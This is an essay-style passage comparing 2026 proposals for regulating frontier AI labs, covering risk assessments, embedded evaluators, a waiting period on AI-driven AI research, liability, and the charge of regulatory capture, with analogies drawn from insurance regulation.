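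In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. He opposes a general pause.

Companies would have to assess a new frontier model each time they began to train it or use it internally. This timing would cover dangers that arise before release, like the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would go further than a feedback letter, because they could see drafts and watch the company make decisions. Insurance examiners do something similar when they test risk management inside a firm, but their visits are temporary. An agency would need to rotate its evaluators, because those who work beside the same employees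 for years may become sympathetic to them.

The speed limit is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a much more capable model to help improve later ones. Like a capital requirement, it would apply even if the lab considered its model safe. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the speed limit would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He considers the estimate highly uncertain.

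Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and it postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Lifland calculates that the postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. A record of changed decisions should therefore include an estimate of how much difference each change made.

Lifland supports the assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, but wants an early pause and an international agreement. Lifland would also rather limit the computing power labs use for AI research than make permission depend on arguments about a model's safety. Such arguments involve contested judgements, and computing power is easier to measure. Insurance regulation combines a fixed formula with each firm's own reasoned assessment of its risks, and AI regulation could do the same.

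Amodei's outline also addresses harm to outsiders. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that a lab that complies with regulation should still face lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. Unlike a small fixed fine, damages can bring a lab's own costs closer to the harm it causes. But victims would have to prove fault, and the lab would have to be able to pay.

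Neither proposal's main recommendations include common scenarios or a record of changed decisions. Both measures would take little work to add, since embedded evaluators could keep the record and the agency that licenses testers could write the scenarios.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the argument that compliance is a fixed cost that big labs can absorb and small developers can't. If an assessment costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion, but 20% for a company that earns $100 million.

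American insurance law exempts smaller firms, and Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI. Its June framework would cover a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). In October, Sacks wrote that some ideas in an Anthropic-drafted bill could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Much of this disagreement is about where to set the threshold, which regulators can adjust. Exempting small developers also has a drawback, because safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

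The worry about who writes the rules is harder to answer. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A standard built from labs' own assessments, along the lines the IAIS suggests for insurers, would give them influence over that design. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies to Sacks that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to regulatory capture.

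Insurance offers some support for Kahn's view. Trade groups helped shape the American ORSA law, yet regulators refused their main request in the 2026 dispute over capital by risk. The NAIC also published the industry's comment letters, so outsiders could compare what insurers asked for with what they got. An AI regulator should likewise publish every change a lab proposes.
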